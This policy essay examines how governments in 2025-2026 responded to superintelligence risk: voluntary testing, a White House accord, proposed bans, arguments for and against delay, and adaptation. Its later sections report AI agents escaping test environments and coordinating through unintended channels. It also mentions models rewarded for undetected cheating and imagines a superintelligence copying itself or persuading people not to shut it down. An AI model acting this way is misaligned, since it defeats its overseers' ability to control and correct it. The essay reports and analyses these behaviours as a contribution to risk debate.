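### What governments have done

Governments paid less attention to AI safety in 2025 than in the previous two years. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, contrasts the safety summits in Britain in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 with the Paris summit of February 2025, which focused on economic opportunity. That June, the G7 group of rich democracies issued a statement on AI without the word "safety". Britain and the United States removed the word from the names of their AI safety institutes. These changes suggest what governments considered important, although changing a name or a summit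 agenda is neither prevention nor adaptation.

The most important measures of 2026 were voluntary or had not yet become law.

| Measure | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US testing of new models before release | Prevention and adaptation | Voluntary |
| White House accord on company safeguards | Prevention | Voluntary |
| UK programmes for biosecurity and AI incidents | Mostly adaptation | £115 million committed |
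| UK cyber resilience plans | Mostly adaptation | £300 million committed |
| International "Manchester Compact" | Prevention | Planned for November 2027 |
| US and UK bills to ban superintelligence | Prevention | Proposed |

Under Trump's order of 2 June, companies can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The government then tests how well the models can carry out cyberattacks. The results can help defenders prepare and can also show that a model is too dangerous to release. But the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement", according to UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*. Later that month, the administration imposed compulsory export controls on two Anthropic models, but these lasted only 18 days and concerned cyberattacks rather than superintelligence.

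On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of its board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out.

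The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its commitments will eventually become law, according to IANS. The accord does not require the government to propose such a law.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in September. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the United States would seek agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide. The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In November, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pass a ban, though Trump could veto it.

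Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was not the right approach. Without government backing, the bill is unlikely to become law, because bills from individual MPs rarely do.

Britain's institute for studying the danger, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which gets roughly $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree the Manchester Compact under Britain's presidency. His four proposed guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but do not include a ban.

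### Ban it, slow it down or carry on?

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think that slowing its development is not enough. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that a slower route would have the same outcome. He wants a coalition of countries to ban superintelligence at home and use Western control over chips to deter others from building it. Some employees of AI companies agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, supported the Sanders bill and called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

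In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on companies to slow down while governments wrote national and international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also publicly supported slowing down. Altman criticised companies that would slow down only if others did, according to Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te”*, a Romanian article based on reporting by The Guardian. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic say they have each paused development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards. Competition therefore seems to allow short pauses, but nobody has shown that it allows long ones.

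In November, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving but that the industry should rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely. Days earlier, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude model had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Wang thought a good future probably required companies to depart from the "default path". Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, objected on social media that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it.

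Other people think that a halt would do harm. Some expect superintelligence to cure diseases and end scarcity, so more people would die if it were delayed, and others fear that China would gain the lead. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal argues that the focus on extinction distracts from the more obvious danger of people misusing AI. It also points out that the alarming incidents of 2026 happened during tests, after developers had rewarded models for undetected cheating and disabled normal safeguards. This is good evidence that better security would have stopped those models, but it is less reassuring about models that are better at getting around security.

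### Resignation, competition or low concern?

Governments had few binding preventive measures to cut in 2025, because the safety summits of the previous two years had produced mainly voluntary promises. Attention to safety fell that year, then partly recovered after the incidents of summer 2026. Belief in inevitability does not explain either change very well.

In the United States, competition and low concern explain limited efforts to prevent superintelligence better than a belief that it is unstoppable. Trump does not think the danger is real. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, he was due to sign a broader version of the June order in May but held it back, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote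 Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the delay to concerns that the order could make American AI less competitive. Trump wants the United States to build the most powerful AI, so he could support its development without thinking it is inevitable.

France had changed its position for similar reasons before Trump returned to office. In 2022 it proposed extending the European Union's AI law to general-purpose models. By late 2023 it opposed binding rules for them, after the French company Mistral raised €105 million to build such models. Kraus links the reversal to Mistral, whose co-founder, a former French minister, had warned that the law could kill the company. Officials who had simply lost hope of controlling AI would have had no reason to worry about the rules harming Mistral.

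Belief in inevitability still plays a part in competition. The claim that China will build superintelligence anyway can make restraint look pointless even to an official who fears the technology. If China offered a joint halt that inspectors could verify, a government discouraged by this belief would accept, whereas one that wanted to win would find another objection. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Washington will propose a warning system with China for AI incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. That suggests some willingness to cooperate, but such a system would not require either country to slow down.

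Britain provides the best evidence that fatalism has an effect, because its government rejected a specific measure as futile. But a few weeks later, ministers used the same fact, that Britain cannot control AI alone, to argue for a treaty. By late November, the main change was that they were more worried. An AI-enabled cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and the AI Security Institute had written to warn Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The prospects for an agreement had hardly improved, since Trump still rejected international guardrails.

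### Would prevention work?

Governments can affect the timing of superintelligence because only a few companies are close to building it. When the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company switched them off. But a company can continue its research after withdrawing a product, so a halt to development would have to cover training and internal use.

The value of delay depends on what researchers do with the time. Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making it reliably do what people intend. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and a two-year delay would give researchers a one in four chance of finding a method that halves it. The delay would lower the risk by 1.25 percentage points, equivalent to saving 100 million lives in a world of 8 billion people. If superintelligence would otherwise save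 5 million lives a year through better medicine, the delay would result in 10 million deaths that it would have prevented.

The delay in this example is clearly worthwhile. But if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent, the same delay would save only 1 million lives and lose 10 million. Miotti claims that slowing down achieves nothing, which is right only if researchers have no chance of success. The case for a permanent ban is stronger if their chance is very small and the danger is large.

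Advanced chips are a bottleneck, much like enriched uranium, because the first superintelligence would probably need one of the world's largest computing clusters. But the bottleneck would not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. A ban might slow that fall by discouraging research, but governments would still have to watch more and more companies.

The two leading countries would also need a shared interest in stopping. When the United States and the Soviet Union promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they asked other countries to give up nuclear weapons but kept their own. A ban on superintelligence would require both leading countries to give up something they hope to gain. In this respect it is more like the ozone treaty, under which the main producers of CFCs agreed to stop making them.

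CFC producers could switch to other chemicals. Miotti suggests that ordinary AI could similarly replace superintelligence, because his proposed ban would still allow AI for defence, science and business. But companies might reach superintelligence by improving those same systems, so the British and American bills would have to set a limit that developers could recognise before they exceeded it.

Governments have sometimes agreed on limits to a technology in advance. In another Lords debate in January, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, a peer cited the British committee that proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos long before scientists could reach it. However, that limit did not require governments to give up a technology they thought would decide which country was the most powerful.

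### Can people adapt after losing control?

People can recover from a limited loss of control. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament how AI agents escaped their operators' limits in the summer of 2026. One exploited an unknown software flaw to leave its test environment, and in another case hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had intended them to use. Operators could still stop these systems. Narayan said existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

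Governments can prepare for similar failures. Emergency teams can practise disconnecting infected networks, and hospitals can keep paper records and backups that no AI system can reach. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that Narayan has advised people to open a second bank account in case a cyberattack disables their first. Clement-Jones's emergency shutdown power would also help, but only while the authorities knew which computers to switch off.

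A lasting loss of control would differ from most other hazards because the system could interfere with the recovery. Most adaptation relies on the hazard not responding to what people do. A flood can't search for weak points in a new wall, and a virus can evolve but can't plan around a health ministry's response. A superintelligence might copy itself to new computers as fast as people disconnected the old ones, or persuade some people not to disconnect them.

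Some preparation might help even after a catastrophe. The Breakthrough Journal describes a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of people but would not cause extinction, because there are too few warheads. If AI started such a war, food stockpiles could save many of the survivors, but they would help much less if the AI system were still working against people.

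In the basic decision model, adaptation makes prevention less valuable by reducing the damage a disaster would do. If nothing can reduce the damage from a permanent loss of control, spending on adaptation gives a government no reason to spend less on prevention. Britain's £115 million for biosecurity and incident response is a sensible precaution against escaped agents and engineered diseases, but it is not a substitute for keeping control.
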